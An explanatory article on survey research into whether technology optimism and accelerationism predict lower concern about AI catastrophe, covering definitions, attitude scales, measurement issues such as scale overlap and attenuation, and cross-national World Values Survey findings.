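# Technology optimism and accelerationism as predictors of low concern about AI risk

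## What do technology optimism, accelerationism and AI risk concern mean?

Technology optimism, or techno-optimism, is the general belief that technology brings, or will bring, more good than harm. Many people hold it without ever having argued for it. Accelerationism is the narrower and more deliberate position that people should develop technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, faster and with few restraints. AI risk concern is how worried a person is about harm from AI. Here it refers to worry about an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or damage on a similar scale, rather than harms such as lost jobs or faked videos.

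Technology optimism plausibly lowers concern about AI risk, since someone who thinks well of vaccines, aeroplanes and the internet will presumably expect AI to turn out well too. Researchers can use surveys to test whether it does, how strongly and why, but loose wording can easily lead to a wrong answer.

The word "techno-optimist" has both a mild sense and a much stronger one. An Oxford University Press textbook chapter, *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, uses the mild sense, in which optimists hold that people are much better off than ever before, largely because of innovation, but admit that some technologies have done no good. In *Scholars explain the ideology that says technology is the answer*, Avle and Hardy (2024) use the stronger sense, in which a techno-optimist thinks technological progress can solve every human problem and objects even to a city's cap on new Uber drivers. Their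 main example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a 5,000-word manifesto for unrestricted technological progress in 2023. An optimist in the textbook's sense could easily reject that manifesto.

### Danaher's analysis of techno-optimism

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), John Danaher tried to give the idea a firmer structure. His opening example is Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, who told a journalist in 2019 that "you can invent your way out of any box" when asked what anyone could do about climate change. Danaher treats this sort of optimism as a stance, meaning a collection of beliefs and attitudes with some commitment to them over time. Its central belief is that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. He means technology as a whole, and considers optimism only about mobile phones or only about gene editing less interesting.

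Techno-optimists differ in how far they think the good outweighs the bad, and in the period they have in mind. Danaher first lists past, present and future, but excludes the past in a footnote on the grounds that someone who thinks life used to be better is really a pessimist. His example of optimism about the present is Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, which presents many statistics on life expectancy, child mortality and poverty. His example of optimism about the future is the transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Some transhumanists take a bleak view of the present, in which people still age and die.

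Optimists also differ in how certain they are, from those convinced that the good must prevail to those who think it might, and in the role they give technology. Danaher combines three of these features into strong, moderate and weak forms of optimism, but allows that a person may hold a strong view on one feature and a weak view on another.

| Form | How far the good prevails | How sure this is | What technology contributes |
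|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | It is both necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | It is important |
| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | It is important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

The column on certainty matters most for AI. Someone who thinks it 70 per cent likely that the good will prevail is a moderate optimist, and can still give catastrophe a probability of up to 30 per cent. Only a strong optimist is certain enough to rule it out. The period that the optimism covers matters too. Danaher observes that many writers who celebrate present progress also regard it as fragile, and that awareness of existential threats can make them rather conservative, more anxious to keep what humanity has than to transform it.

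Danaher's definition is stricter than the everyday one in one respect. He rejects the simpler idea that an optimist just believes technology makes things better. If the world were in a bad way, he argues, a future with one extra ice cream a week for everybody would be an improvement but would not justify optimism. The broader definition, that technology does more good than harm, includes people who think the world is in a bad way but would be worse without technology. It is more practical for studying public opinion, because many people have a view about what technology does but no settled view about whether good outweighs evil overall.

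Danaher defends only a modest form of technology optimism. He finds the strong forms indefensible, mainly because nobody can predict technological development far ahead, though he adds that this counts equally against confident pessimism. His modest form is based on human agency. It holds that it is at least possible for technology to help the good prevail, that whether it does depends partly on collective effort, and that people are more likely to make that effort if they believe they can succeed. The effort includes building institutions that select which ideas become machines, and Danaher counts markets, democracies, science and legal regulators among the existing ones. An optimist of this kind has no reason to oppose rules for AI as such, and may well want them.

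### Dispositions, attitudes and worldviews

A survey respondent who agrees that technology does more good than harm might be expressing a temperament, a judgement about whatever device came to mind, or a considered philosophy, and these need different names.

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, which can be virtually anything, such as a politician, a painting or a rule at work. People can therefore have attitudes towards AI. Psychologists mostly agree that people can store these evaluations in memory and retrieve them when needed, though some argue that people construct them afresh each time somebody asks.

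A disposition is a more general tendency to judge many things in the same way, and it stays fairly stable in a person over time. Hepler and Albarracín (2013), in *Attitudes Without Objects*, studied a very broad disposition, the tendency to like or dislike things in general. They had people rate 16 unrelated things, including camping, taxes, cold showers and taxidermy, and averaged each person's ratings. Eighty students took the test twice, a month apart, and their scores ranked them in much the same order both times. High scorers also tended to think better of a fictional microwave oven after reading three positive and three negative made-up reviews of it. If technology optimism is a disposition, it is a narrower one, a readiness to think well of technologies, including ones the person barely knows.

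A worldview is a set of connected beliefs for which a person can give arguments. *Primal World Beliefs* (2019) recalls the nineteenth-century notion of a *Weltanschauung*, an amalgam of religious, political and moral doctrines that supposedly determined how people behave. Accelerationism belongs under this heading. It has premises, and an opponent can attack them one by one, which nobody can do with a cheerful temperament. (Researchers do not always respect the distinction. Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, put worldviews among the dispositions, as their title shows.)

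A person can have a favourable attitude, a disposition or a worldview without the other two, because they have different sources. A dairy farmer might have a favourable attitude towards a milking robot after years of working with it, but distrust nearly every other new machine. A retired teacher might be disposed to welcome each new gadget but have no theory of progress. An economist might have a worldview that favours faster AI development, and argue for it using growth figures, but be slow by temperament to adopt new technology. All three could easily get the same score on a single survey question about "technology".

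The public may also lack a stable disposition toward technology. *Cognitive Structures in the Perception of Modern Technologies* (Daamen, Van der Lans and Midden, 1990) reports two surveys, of 197 and 2,037 people, in which attitudes to "technology in general" shifted with the way the interviewer introduced the subject. Those general attitudes had only moderate to negligible relations with attitudes to particular areas of technology. The areas fell into clusters, including one for reproductive technologies, one for computers, automation and communications, and one for nuclear energy and military technology. The surveys are decades old and did not measure attitudes to today's AI, but they are a good reason not to assume that a general disposition toward technology exists.

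### Liking AI, regulating AI and expecting catastrophe

Liking AI, supporting its regulation and expecting it to cause catastrophe are also different things. Liking AI is an attitude. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) study one version of it in *Conditional Values*, using answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Earlier research they review found that one person can hold both positive and negative attitudes to AI. Supporting regulation is a preference about what governments should do, so it depends on what a person thinks of governments as well as AI. Expecting catastrophe is a forecast, and people in the field call a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe p(doom).

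An invented survey respondent, a bookkeeper called Ingrid, rates AI's effect on her life 9 out of 10 because it has taken over the dullest third of her job. She rates new AI regulation 3 out of 10 because she expects any rules to favour the largest companies and drive research abroad. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 per cent and says it worries her a good deal. These answers are consistent, because she thinks that a useful product may have terrible successors and that her government would handle AI badly. A researcher would classify her as unconcerned if they had only her first answer, and might classify her as an accelerationist if they had only her second.

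Two people can both put the risk from AI at 5 per cent yet differ in how much they worry about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and asked separately how large people judged the risk to be, how confident they were in that judgement, and how high a priority they gave to reducing it.

### What "predicts" means in a survey

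When survey researchers write that optimism predicts low concern, they mean that knowing how optimistic a person is helps them guess how concerned that person is. Three numbers measure how much it helps, and an invented survey shows how those numbers are related.

In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people rate their technology optimism and their worry about an AI catastrophe from 0 to 10, and the two ratings have a correlation of −0.30. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. The minus sign here means that more optimistic people tend to worry less. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, about 200 of the 500 most optimistic people will still be among the 500 most worried.

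A regression coefficient expresses the same link in points on the scale. Here each extra point of optimism goes with 0.30 of a point less worry. The method becomes useful when the researcher adds controls, which are other characteristics that might account for the link. Say the survey also measured trust in technology companies, again from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and that trust has a correlation of 0.50 with optimism and −0.30 with worry. With both in the equation,

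predicted worry = constant − 0.20 × optimism − 0.20 × trust.

The coefficient for optimism has shrunk by a third. Among people who trust technology companies equally, an extra point of optimism now goes with 0.20 points less worry.

The share of variance explained measures how much of the difference between people's worry scores the equation accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so optimism alone explains 0.09, or 9 per cent. Trust alone also explains 9 per cent. Together they explain 12 per cent rather than 18 because they overlap, so optimism adds only 3 percentage points to what trust explains. The other 88 per cent comes from things the equation leaves out, including noise in people's answers.

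Among 271 students, Hepler and Albarracín found a correlation of 0.23 between the general tendency to like things and liking the imaginary microwave oven. After they controlled for 17 other measures, the coefficient was still 0.21, in units of standard deviations. But the full model explained only about 5 per cent of the variance, after an adjustment for the number of predictors. A link can therefore be quite robust and still be of very little use for predicting any one person's attitude.

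None of these numbers establishes causation. Hepler and Albarracín say in a footnote that they mean prediction only in the statistical sense. Optimism about technology might make people worry less about AI, but coming to fear AI might also make people less optimistic about technology in general. Or something else, such as a trusting temperament, could produce both the optimism and the low concern. Statistical controls help rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers measured well.

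### Two rival expectations

The main question is whether people who think well of technology in general worry less about an AI catastrophe, and by how much. One view is that they do, because most people know little about AI and judge it by their general outlook. Peters and Slovic made a similar argument about nuclear power. They found that worldviews and affect (the good or bad feelings that something evokes) each helped predict support for it, and concluded that both help people orient themselves in a complicated and sometimes dangerous world. If people judge AI the same way, technology optimism and worry about AI should be clearly negatively correlated, even after reasonable controls.

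The rival expectation is that people treat AI as an exception. The textbook optimist already accepts that some technologies turn out badly, and could count AI among them. Flanders and Nungsari see a link between general optimism about science and approval of AI, but they note that AI raises its own questions about machine decision-making, opacity, surveillance and work. The clusters that Daamen and colleagues found suggest that the link may depend on which technologies people group with AI. If they class it with computers, a good opinion of technology may well extend to it, but if they class it with nuclear weapons, the correlation between their opinion of computers and their worry about AI should be close to zero.

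Both expectations could be right about different outcomes. People who are optimistic about technology might also tend to like AI, which is a judgement much like the ones people make about other products. Their optimism might have little to do with whether they expect catastrophe, which is a forecast about systems nobody has used yet.

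## How are general technology optimism and attitudes toward AI measured?

Testing these expectations requires separate scores for what a person thinks of technology and what they expect from AI. Psychologists usually get such scores from questionnaires. Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement in a list, on a scale of five or six points, and their score is the sum or average of their answers. A list works better than a single question because people may misread a statement or answer with a recent frustration in mind, and such errors partly cancel out over several statements.

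In these scales, a factor is a group of statements that people tend to answer alike, which researchers take as a sign of one underlying attitude. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of statements are correlated. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and many researchers want at least 0.70. A high alpha shows that the answers are related, but the statements could still measure something other than technology optimism.

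### Scales for technology in general

Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer (2016), in *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction*, used questions very close to the plain meaning of technology optimism. Strong believers in progress agreed that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable, create opportunities for the next generation and leave the world better off, according to the summary in *People Who Trust Technology Are Happier* (2016). The researchers wanted to know whether a secular belief could make people as satisfied with their lives as religion seems to. In a nationally representative Dutch sample, belief in progress predicted life satisfaction better than religious belief did. The University of Cologne's *Did you know that believing in scientific progress makes people more satisfied* (2016) reports that, across 72 countries, believers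 in progress were more satisfied in 69, whereas religious people were more satisfied in only 23 and less satisfied in ten.

Stavrova and colleagues traced the link between belief in progress and life satisfaction partly to personal control. People who believed in progress felt more in charge of their own lives, and people who felt in charge were more satisfied. So a high score on these questions may reflect how secure somebody feels as well as what they think of technology.

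Belief in the benefits of science is easy to confuse with the belief that science can answer everything. In *Dare to know! The existential costs of a faith in science*, Folk, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) separated the two. They narrowed 20 statements from three older scales to 12, which formed three factors of four statements each. Scientific optimism includes the statement that "science and technology are making our lives healthier and easier". Scientism includes the statement that scientific knowledge is the only real kind. Scientific reductionism concerns explaining religious or mystical matters in scientific terms.

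Among 501 American adults, the optimism statements had an alpha of 0.83 and the scientism statements 0.88. The two scores had a correlation of 0.42, so they shared only about 18 per cent of their variance. Optimism correlated positively with a sense of meaning in life (0.12), while scientism correlated negatively (−0.22). Combining the scores would probably have hidden both relations. The three-factor structure was replicated in a sample of 500 Americans working in science and engineering. In that sample, scientific optimism had almost no correlation (0.08) with optimism about life in general, which suggests that the scale measures more than an optimistic temperament.

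The scale has weaknesses as a measure of technology optimism. One of its four optimism statements is that the federal government should support basic research, and another is that most scientists want to improve life for the average person. Someone who loves technology but dislikes public spending or distrusts scientists would score lower on these. Also, the average score was 4.85, where possible scores ranged from 1 to 6, so the sample contained few pessimists and the scale mostly separated fairly optimistic people from very optimistic ones.

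The optimism part of the Technology Readiness Index is narrower, because most of its statements concern convenience in daily life. The index measures how ready people are to take up new technology, and companies can use it to sort their customers. For the current version, described in *An Updated and Streamlined Technology Readiness Index*, Parasuraman and Colby surveyed 878 American adults and kept 16 statements, four each for optimism, innovativeness, discomfort and insecurity. The four parts had reliabilities (alpha) of 0.70 to 0.83. The optimism statements are that new technologies improve the quality of life, and that technology gives people more freedom of mobility, gives them more control over their daily lives and makes the respondent more productive. Someone could agree with all four and still think that technology is doing grave damage to the environment.

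Parasuraman and Colby score insecurity separately from optimism, so a person can score high on both. But the insecurity statements are about dependence, distraction, weaker relationships and doing business online, and no statement in the index describes anything close to a catastrophe. The researchers also tested a statement that many new technologies have health or safety risks that people discover only after using them, but did not include it in the final list.

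*Attitudes towards technology and their relationship with pro-environmental behaviour* (2024) introduces the general attitudes towards technology (GATT) scale, which has 15 statements and gives separate scores for techno-optimistic, techno-pessimistic and techno-fix attitudes. The researchers tested it in three Swiss samples of 552, 547 and 549 people. A techno-fix attitude is a readiness to leave a problem to technology rather than change one's own behaviour. *The Environmental Attitudes Inventory* includes a similar statement about solving most environmental problems with technology.

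In the Swiss study, people with stronger techno-fix attitudes had weaker intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Techno-optimists had stronger intentions, apparently because they were more concerned about climate change. Techno-pessimists were also more concerned. An important difference from AI is that technology is a large part of the proposed remedy for climate change, whereas it would be the cause of an AI catastrophe. But the study shows that optimism about technology can go together with more concern about a global threat, and that expecting a technological fix is more likely than optimism to make people complacent.

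This expectation is close to technosolutionism, the belief that technology is better suited than other means to solve social problems. Northeastern University's *Is Technology Uniquely Placed to Solve Our Problems?* presents a scale for this belief, published in *Business & Society*. The answers formed two factors, one for near-term solutions and one for long-term solutions. High scorers were more likely to prefer a robot over a human as a replacement for a worker, and to prefer AI managers to human ones. Both preferences concern the use of AI at work and don't measure expectations of catastrophe.

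The Affinity for Technology Interaction scale measures how inclined people are to engage with technology, not how optimistic they are about it. Franke, Attig and Wessel (2018) define affinity as "the tendency to actively engage in intensive technology interaction" and base it on need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking. *Humanoid patient robot for diagnostic training in medical and psychiatric education* lists all nine statements in the scale, which include "I like testing the functions of new technical systems". None mentions progress, benefit or harm. *A multi-method psychometric assessment of the affinity for technology interaction (ATI) scale* (Lezhnina and Kismihók, 2020) reanalysed answers from 240 Americans and found a single factor and a reliability of 0.90. Scores were most closely related to interest in technology and to "geekism". A security researcher who enjoys taking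 systems apart could score near the maximum and still be pessimistic about technology because of what she finds.

### Scales for attitudes toward AI

Researchers disagree on whether liking AI and disliking it are opposite ends of one attitude. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 statements and gives separate positive and negative scores. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2023) retested this two-score structure and related the scores to personality and trust. They have since published a ten-item version. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026), they stress that public attitudes to AI are ambivalent, which a general scale should capture.

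Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, built the ATTARI-12, a scale that gives a single score. It has four statements about what people think of AI, four about what they feel and four about what they would do, and half of each set is worded negatively. In a sample of 490 Americans, alpha was 0.93. One general factor accounted for 79 per cent of the variance the statements shared, and the remaining 21 per cent came from the negative wording. Scores correlated at 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants and 0.68 with attitudes to robots, so the scale seems to capture a general liking for this kind of machine.

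The AI Attitudes Inventory provides evidence that positive and negative attitudes toward AI are separate. Krägeloh (2025) tested 96 candidate statements, many of them reworded from questionnaires about robots, on 604 American adults in January 2024. The final inventory has eight positive statements (alpha 0.93) and eight negative ones (alpha 0.91). The two scores correlated at only −0.29, so they shared about 8 per cent of their variance. More educated people had more positive attitudes but no fewer negative ones. People with more symptoms of depression, anxiety or stress scored slightly higher on both scales.

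The disagreement may be partly due to the content of the statements. Krägeloh's positive statements mention better healthcare, personalised services and sustainability, while the negative ones mention privacy, manipulation and cyber-attacks. A person can consistently believe that AI will improve hospitals and erode privacy, so these statements should be less opposed than "I like AI" and "I dislike AI" would be. Separate scores are more useful for research on concern about catastrophe, because a single score can give a worried enthusiast the same result as someone with no strong feelings.

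Two very short scales are also in use. The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has two statements about acceptance and three about fear. The AI Attitude Scale has four statements. An earlier version, described in Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)*, had a fifth, reverse-scored statement that AI is a threat to humans. The five statements split into two factors, and Grassini removed the one about threat. The split could mean that seeing AI as a threat is different from disliking it. It could also be an effect of wording, since reversed statements often group separately from the others, as they did in the ATTARI-12.

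| Scale | Statements | Closest statement to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIS | 20 | AI might take control of people |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | None |
| AI Attitudes Inventory | 16 | AI will harm humanity and society |
| ATAI | 5 | AI will destroy humankind |
| AI Attitude Scale, final version | 4 | None |

Of these scales, only the ATAI explicitly mentions the end of humanity, and that statement counts toward the same fear score as one about job losses. Someone who expects job losses but dismisses extinction could therefore get the same score as someone with the opposite views. In the AI Attitudes Inventory, "harm humanity and society" could mean extinction or something as minor as bad advertising. Another of its negative statements, that something bad might happen if AI developed into living beings, is closer to science fiction than to most arguments about catastrophe. None of these scales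 includes a probability estimate, so researchers who want one have to ask for it separately, as Guingrich and Graziano did with their p(doom) items.

### Is there one general concern about AI?

The lack of questions about catastrophe would matter less if people who worry about one harm from AI also worried about the others. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, tested this. In October 2025, it recruited 403 people in the United States, who rated their concern about 16 issues from 0 to 4. The issues included low-quality AI content, lost jobs, armed drones, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. One factor accounted for about half of the variance in the answers. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48.

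The factor and the correlations that Travis M. presents as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern are nearly the same evidence. If every pair among 16 questions had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the largest factor would necessarily account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51 per cent, of the variance. Some of that shared variance may also come from answering habits, because people used the same five options 16 times in a row.

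The average of all 16 ratings is still a very consistent score, with an alpha of about 0.94 when calculated from the average correlation, but it is a poor substitute for a question about catastrophe. Two concerns with a correlation of 0.48 share only 23 per cent of their variance, so many people must be worried about deepfakes but not about superintelligence, or the reverse. The superintelligence question is also limited, because the survey defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, and a person could be concerned about that because of work or human dignity without expecting anybody to die.

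Answers also depend on whether a question asks about the respondent's own life or about society. At the start of the survey, 35 per cent chose one of the two highest levels of concern for AI's effects on their own lives, but 55 per cent did so for its effects on society. Only 2.4 per cent were more concerned for themselves than for society. Scales about personal benefit, such as the optimism part of the Technology Readiness Index, might therefore miss much of how people think technology affects everyone else.

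### Is technology optimism stable enough to be a disposition?

A disposition has to be stable over time, which researchers usually test by asking the same people the same questions twice and correlating the scores. Stein and colleagues did this for the ATTARI-12 with 150 students in Germany, about 31 days apart, and found a correlation of 0.80. That is good stability over a month, but the students were mostly women aged about 21, and the scale measures attitudes toward AI rather than technology in general.

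There is surprisingly little evidence of this kind for general technology optimism. Parasuraman and Colby state that technology readiness does not vary in the short term or change suddenly in response to a stimulus. Their national surveys partly support this, since the average on a short version of the index rose only from 100 in 1999 to 103 in 2009. But an average can stay level even if half the population becomes keener on technology and the other half becomes less keen.

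Even the small rise is hard to interpret. In 1999, 58 per cent of respondents agreed that it was unsafe to do financial business online, and by 2009 only 38 per cent did. Online banking had become ordinary, so people who changed their answer had not necessarily become more optimistic about technology. Parasuraman and Colby thought that the statement had lost its relevance, and survey statements about AI will probably become outdated faster.

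Other scales also lack evidence that people's scores stay stable over time. Lezhnina and Kismihók had no repeated answers to analyse for the affinity scale. Krägeloh did not retest the AI Attitudes Inventory and acknowledges that its scores might reflect stable traits or might depend on the situation. Panel studies, which question the same people over several years, would be the best source of this evidence. The LISS Data Archive lists the work of Stavrova and colleagues among studies that used its Dutch panel, so if the panel has repeated the questions about progress, researchers could check how stable people's answers are. Gnambs (2025) offers a nine-item scale, tested on 1,083 people in Germany, that is short enough for such studies. However, it covers AI in work, healthcare and education, so it would not help track fear of catastrophe.

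Calling technology optimism a disposition is therefore a working assumption. Hepler and Albarracín at least retested their students' general tendency to like things. Daamen and colleagues found that answers shifted, which is a reason to expect technology optimism to be less stable than that tendency.

### When two scales contain nearly the same question

A correlation between technology optimism and attitudes to AI means little if the two questionnaires overlap. The AI Attitude Scale includes the statement "I believe that AI will improve my life", and the Technology Readiness Index includes one that new technologies contribute to a better quality of life. Anybody who thinks of AI when reading the second statement is in effect answering the same question twice. More people presumably do so now than in 2012, when Parasuraman and Colby collected their data and "new technologies" brought smartphones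 to mind.

Two scales can correlate just because they share a question. Suppose each scale has four questions, one of which appears in both. If the seven different questions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the shared question accounts for a quarter of the variance in each total, so the totals have a correlation of 0.25 even though the two topics are unrelated. Real questions are rarely identical or so unrelated, but a correlation of 0.25 would look like a respectable finding in a survey.

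Negative scales can overlap too. The AI Attitudes Inventory includes the statement that the people and organisations developing AI are well-meaning, which is close to the distrust of motives that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured with four techno-skepticism items. Measures of aversion to AI pessimism come even closer to measuring the outcome, concern about AI risk. Krägeloh addressed a similar problem by avoiding strongly emotional wording, so that any link between AI attitudes and anxiety would not come from questions about anxiety in both questionnaires.

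Questions about technology optimism overlap more with questions about liking AI than with questions about catastrophic risk. "Technology improves life" is nearly the same sentence as "AI will improve my life" but has little in common with a numerical estimate of the chance of extinction. So if technology optimism predicts liking AI much better than it predicts fear of catastrophe, part of the difference may come from this overlap. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking about named technologies other than AI, such as vaccines or solar panels, or by asking about technology some weeks before asking about AI.

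### How unreliable scales weaken correlations

Unreliable scales have the opposite effect. Random noise in either score, from misreading, guessing or boredom, has no relation to anything else, so it pulls the correlation towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and a short formula describes it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

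Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between technology optimism and fear of AI. If the true correlation is −0.40, a researcher might measure optimism with the four statements from Folk and colleagues, which have an alpha of 0.83, and fear with the three from the ATAI. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* gives an alpha of 0.66 for that fear score in a German sample. The square root of 0.83 × 0.66 is 0.74, so the expected observed correlation is −0.40 × 0.74, or about −0.30. The share of variance explained drops from 16 per cent to just under 9.

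The expected correlation would be −0.35 with a fear scale as reliable as the ATTARI-12 (0.92 in one of its samples) and −0.26 with a single question about catastrophe whose reliability was only 0.50, even though the people and their opinions are the same. A weaker correlation for catastrophe than for liking AI could arise just because researchers often measure views about catastrophe with one question and liking with twelve.

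The formula can also be reversed to estimate the true correlation, by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the retest of the ATTARI-12, the alphas were 0.91 and 0.89, so the square root is 0.90 and the observed correlation of 0.80 becomes about 0.89. Roughly half of the apparent change over the month may therefore have been noise. The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is often doubtful. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will do so in both questionnaires, and if the questions also overlap, the correction will magnify a correlation that was already too high.

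Noise in a control variable can make optimism look more important than it is. In the invented survey of 1,000 people, optimism had a coefficient of −0.30 by itself and −0.20 after the researcher controlled for trust in technology companies. The second figure assumes that trust was measured perfectly. If the trust score had a reliability of 0.60, its correlation with optimism would fall from 0.50 to 0.39 and its correlation with worry from −0.30 to −0.23. The coefficient for optimism would then be about −0.25. The researcher would wrongly attribute to optimism about half of the 0.10 difference that was due to trust, and could not detect the error from the coefficient alone.

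## Do technology optimists take a more favourable view of AI?

Technology optimists tend to view AI more favourably than other people do, at least in most of the countries that researchers have studied. Technology optimism is much more clearly linked to liking AI than to wanting it regulated.

### Evidence from 24 countries

The largest recent study is *Conditional Values*, which Flanders and Nungsari released in October 2026. Its data come from the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 90 countries since 1981, according to the European University Institute's guide, *World Values Survey*. The 24 countries in the study include Bangladesh, Canada, Egypt, Japan, Kenya, Peru, Sweden and the United States. Interviews began in 2024 in 16 of them and in 2025 in the other eight, so the answers are older than today's leading AI systems.

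In all, 19,389 people thought AI was good for humanity and 14,414 thought it was bad. Most of the other 7,000 or so had never heard of AI or did not know. Flanders and Nungsari trained an XGBoost model to predict from people's other answers whether they thought AI was good or bad. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. The model could use 287 survey items on topics such as trust, religion, family, politics and education. The researchers left out country, language and ethnicity so that the model could not simply learn which nationalities like AI, and they tested it on people whose answers it had not seen.

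The full model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.769. This means that, given one randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good for humanity and one who thinks it is bad, the model has about a 77% chance of assigning the first person the higher probability of being favourable. Random guessing would score 0.50 and perfect ranking 1.00.

The most useful single question for the model was whether science and technology make the world better or worse, which is very close to technology optimism as defined here. IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013) lists a similar question from earlier rounds of the survey. People who answered "better" were more likely to favour AI. People who were more optimistic than others in their country were also more likely to favour it, so the link does not only reflect differences between optimistic and pessimistic countries.

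When Flanders and Nungsari removed this question and retrained the model, the AUC fell to 0.747, or about 22 fewer correct pairs in every 1,000. Guessing would get 500 pairs right and the full model gets 269 more, so the question accounts for about 8 per cent of the model's improvement on chance. Although the question is the best predictor, the test measures only what it adds to 286 other items, some of which can partly replace it. For example, people who believe in progress probably also differ from others in education and respect for experts, and the model can use those answers instead. Removing the remaining questions about science and technology as well lowered the AUC by only another 0.001.

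The question about science and technology was also the most consistent predictor across countries. Flanders and Nungsari fitted separate models for each country ten times, using different groups of respondents. In 20 of the 24 countries, it was among the ten best predictors in at least half of those runs. The next most consistent predictor, gender, did so in only five countries.

This question may predict views of AI so well for several reasons. People who know little about AI may judge it by their view of technology in general, as Peters and Slovic's work on nuclear power would suggest. But most of the other questions were about subjects far from technology, such as religion or immigration, so the comparison was not very demanding. The wording also overlaps, since one question is whether science and technology are good for the world and the other is whether AI is good for humanity. They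 are numbered 118 and 121 in the questionnaire, so respondents probably answered one soon after the other, and some may have wanted to be consistent.

Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two questions measure related but distinct judgements. Their strongest evidence is that the link between the answers varies widely from place to place. If people treated the two as the same question, the link should be strong nearly everywhere.

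### Where the link weakens

To see where the link was weaker, Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups by how similar their values were, without using answers about AI. They then estimated how much more likely people were to favour AI if they were one standard deviation more optimistic about science and technology than others in their country, with ten other sets of values held constant.

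| Group of countries | Share favourable to AI, among those with an opinion | Difference for one standard deviation more optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Secular and liberal (ten, including Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States) | 61.0% | 14.3 percentage points higher |
| Mixed (ten, including Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and Peru) | 57.3% | 8.0 percentage points higher |
| Religious and traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) | 65.7% | Slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero |

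The religious and traditional countries were the least optimistic about science and technology but had the highest share of people favourable to AI. A public can therefore favour AI without such optimism. However, that share excludes people who gave no opinion. There were many of them in Indonesia and Egypt, so those who did answer may not be typical.

The same four countries were also the hardest for the model to predict using data from other countries. When the researchers trained it on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, it scored below 0.55 in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, barely better than guessing. Perhaps people there think of AI less as a scientific project and more as a source of national strength or better administration. Alternatively, the questions may mean something slightly different in translation, which the researchers could not rule out.

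The link also varied across the 11 profiles that Flanders and Nungsari used to group respondents by their values and social position. Among secular, cosmopolitan liberals, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about technology were 16.6 percentage points more likely to favour AI. Among religious traditionalists who were active in associations, the difference was only 4.7 points. It was small and uncertain among people hostile to outsiders and in the largest profile, which combined strict personal morality, low income and education, and support for redistribution.

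The share of people with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across the profiles, so none was close to uniformly for or against it. Differences between the profiles accounted for just 0.7 per cent of the variance in opinion. A person's general worldview is therefore a poor predictor of their view of AI, although optimism about science and technology is a fairly useful one.

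### Freedom to innovate and faith in science

The World Values Survey measures only people's overall opinion of AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) measured approval of AI separately from concern about particular harms. They surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, from a panel that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race.

Palm and colleagues used two statements to measure whether people would let innovation run ahead of knowledge about its side effects. One was that Silicon Valley's innovators should have "the freedom to innovate and progress" while planning intelligently for any collateral effects of AI. The other was the precautionary view that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. They also asked, without mentioning AI, whether science can overcome almost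 any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. They call this measure trust in science, although it is closer to technosolutionism than to trust in scientists.

The table shows the regression coefficients for all three, with controls for use of AI writing tools, gender, race, education, income, party and religiosity. Every answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| View | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI | Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks |
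|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Scientists should understand all problems first | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Science can overcome almost any problem | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Someone who strongly agrees that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate scores six points higher on that question than someone who strongly disagrees. If the two are alike on everything else in the model, the model predicts that the first will be about 2.3 points more in favour of developing AI but only 1.0 point less concerned about it. Part of the difference between these two figures arises because the concern score is an average of eight answers, and averages vary less than single answers do.

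The pattern is reversed for the precautionary statement. People who wanted scientists to understand the problems first were clearly more concerned about AI, but nearly as supportive of developing it as everyone else. Many people seem to want both AI and a careful release, which a single scale from "for" to "against" would not show.

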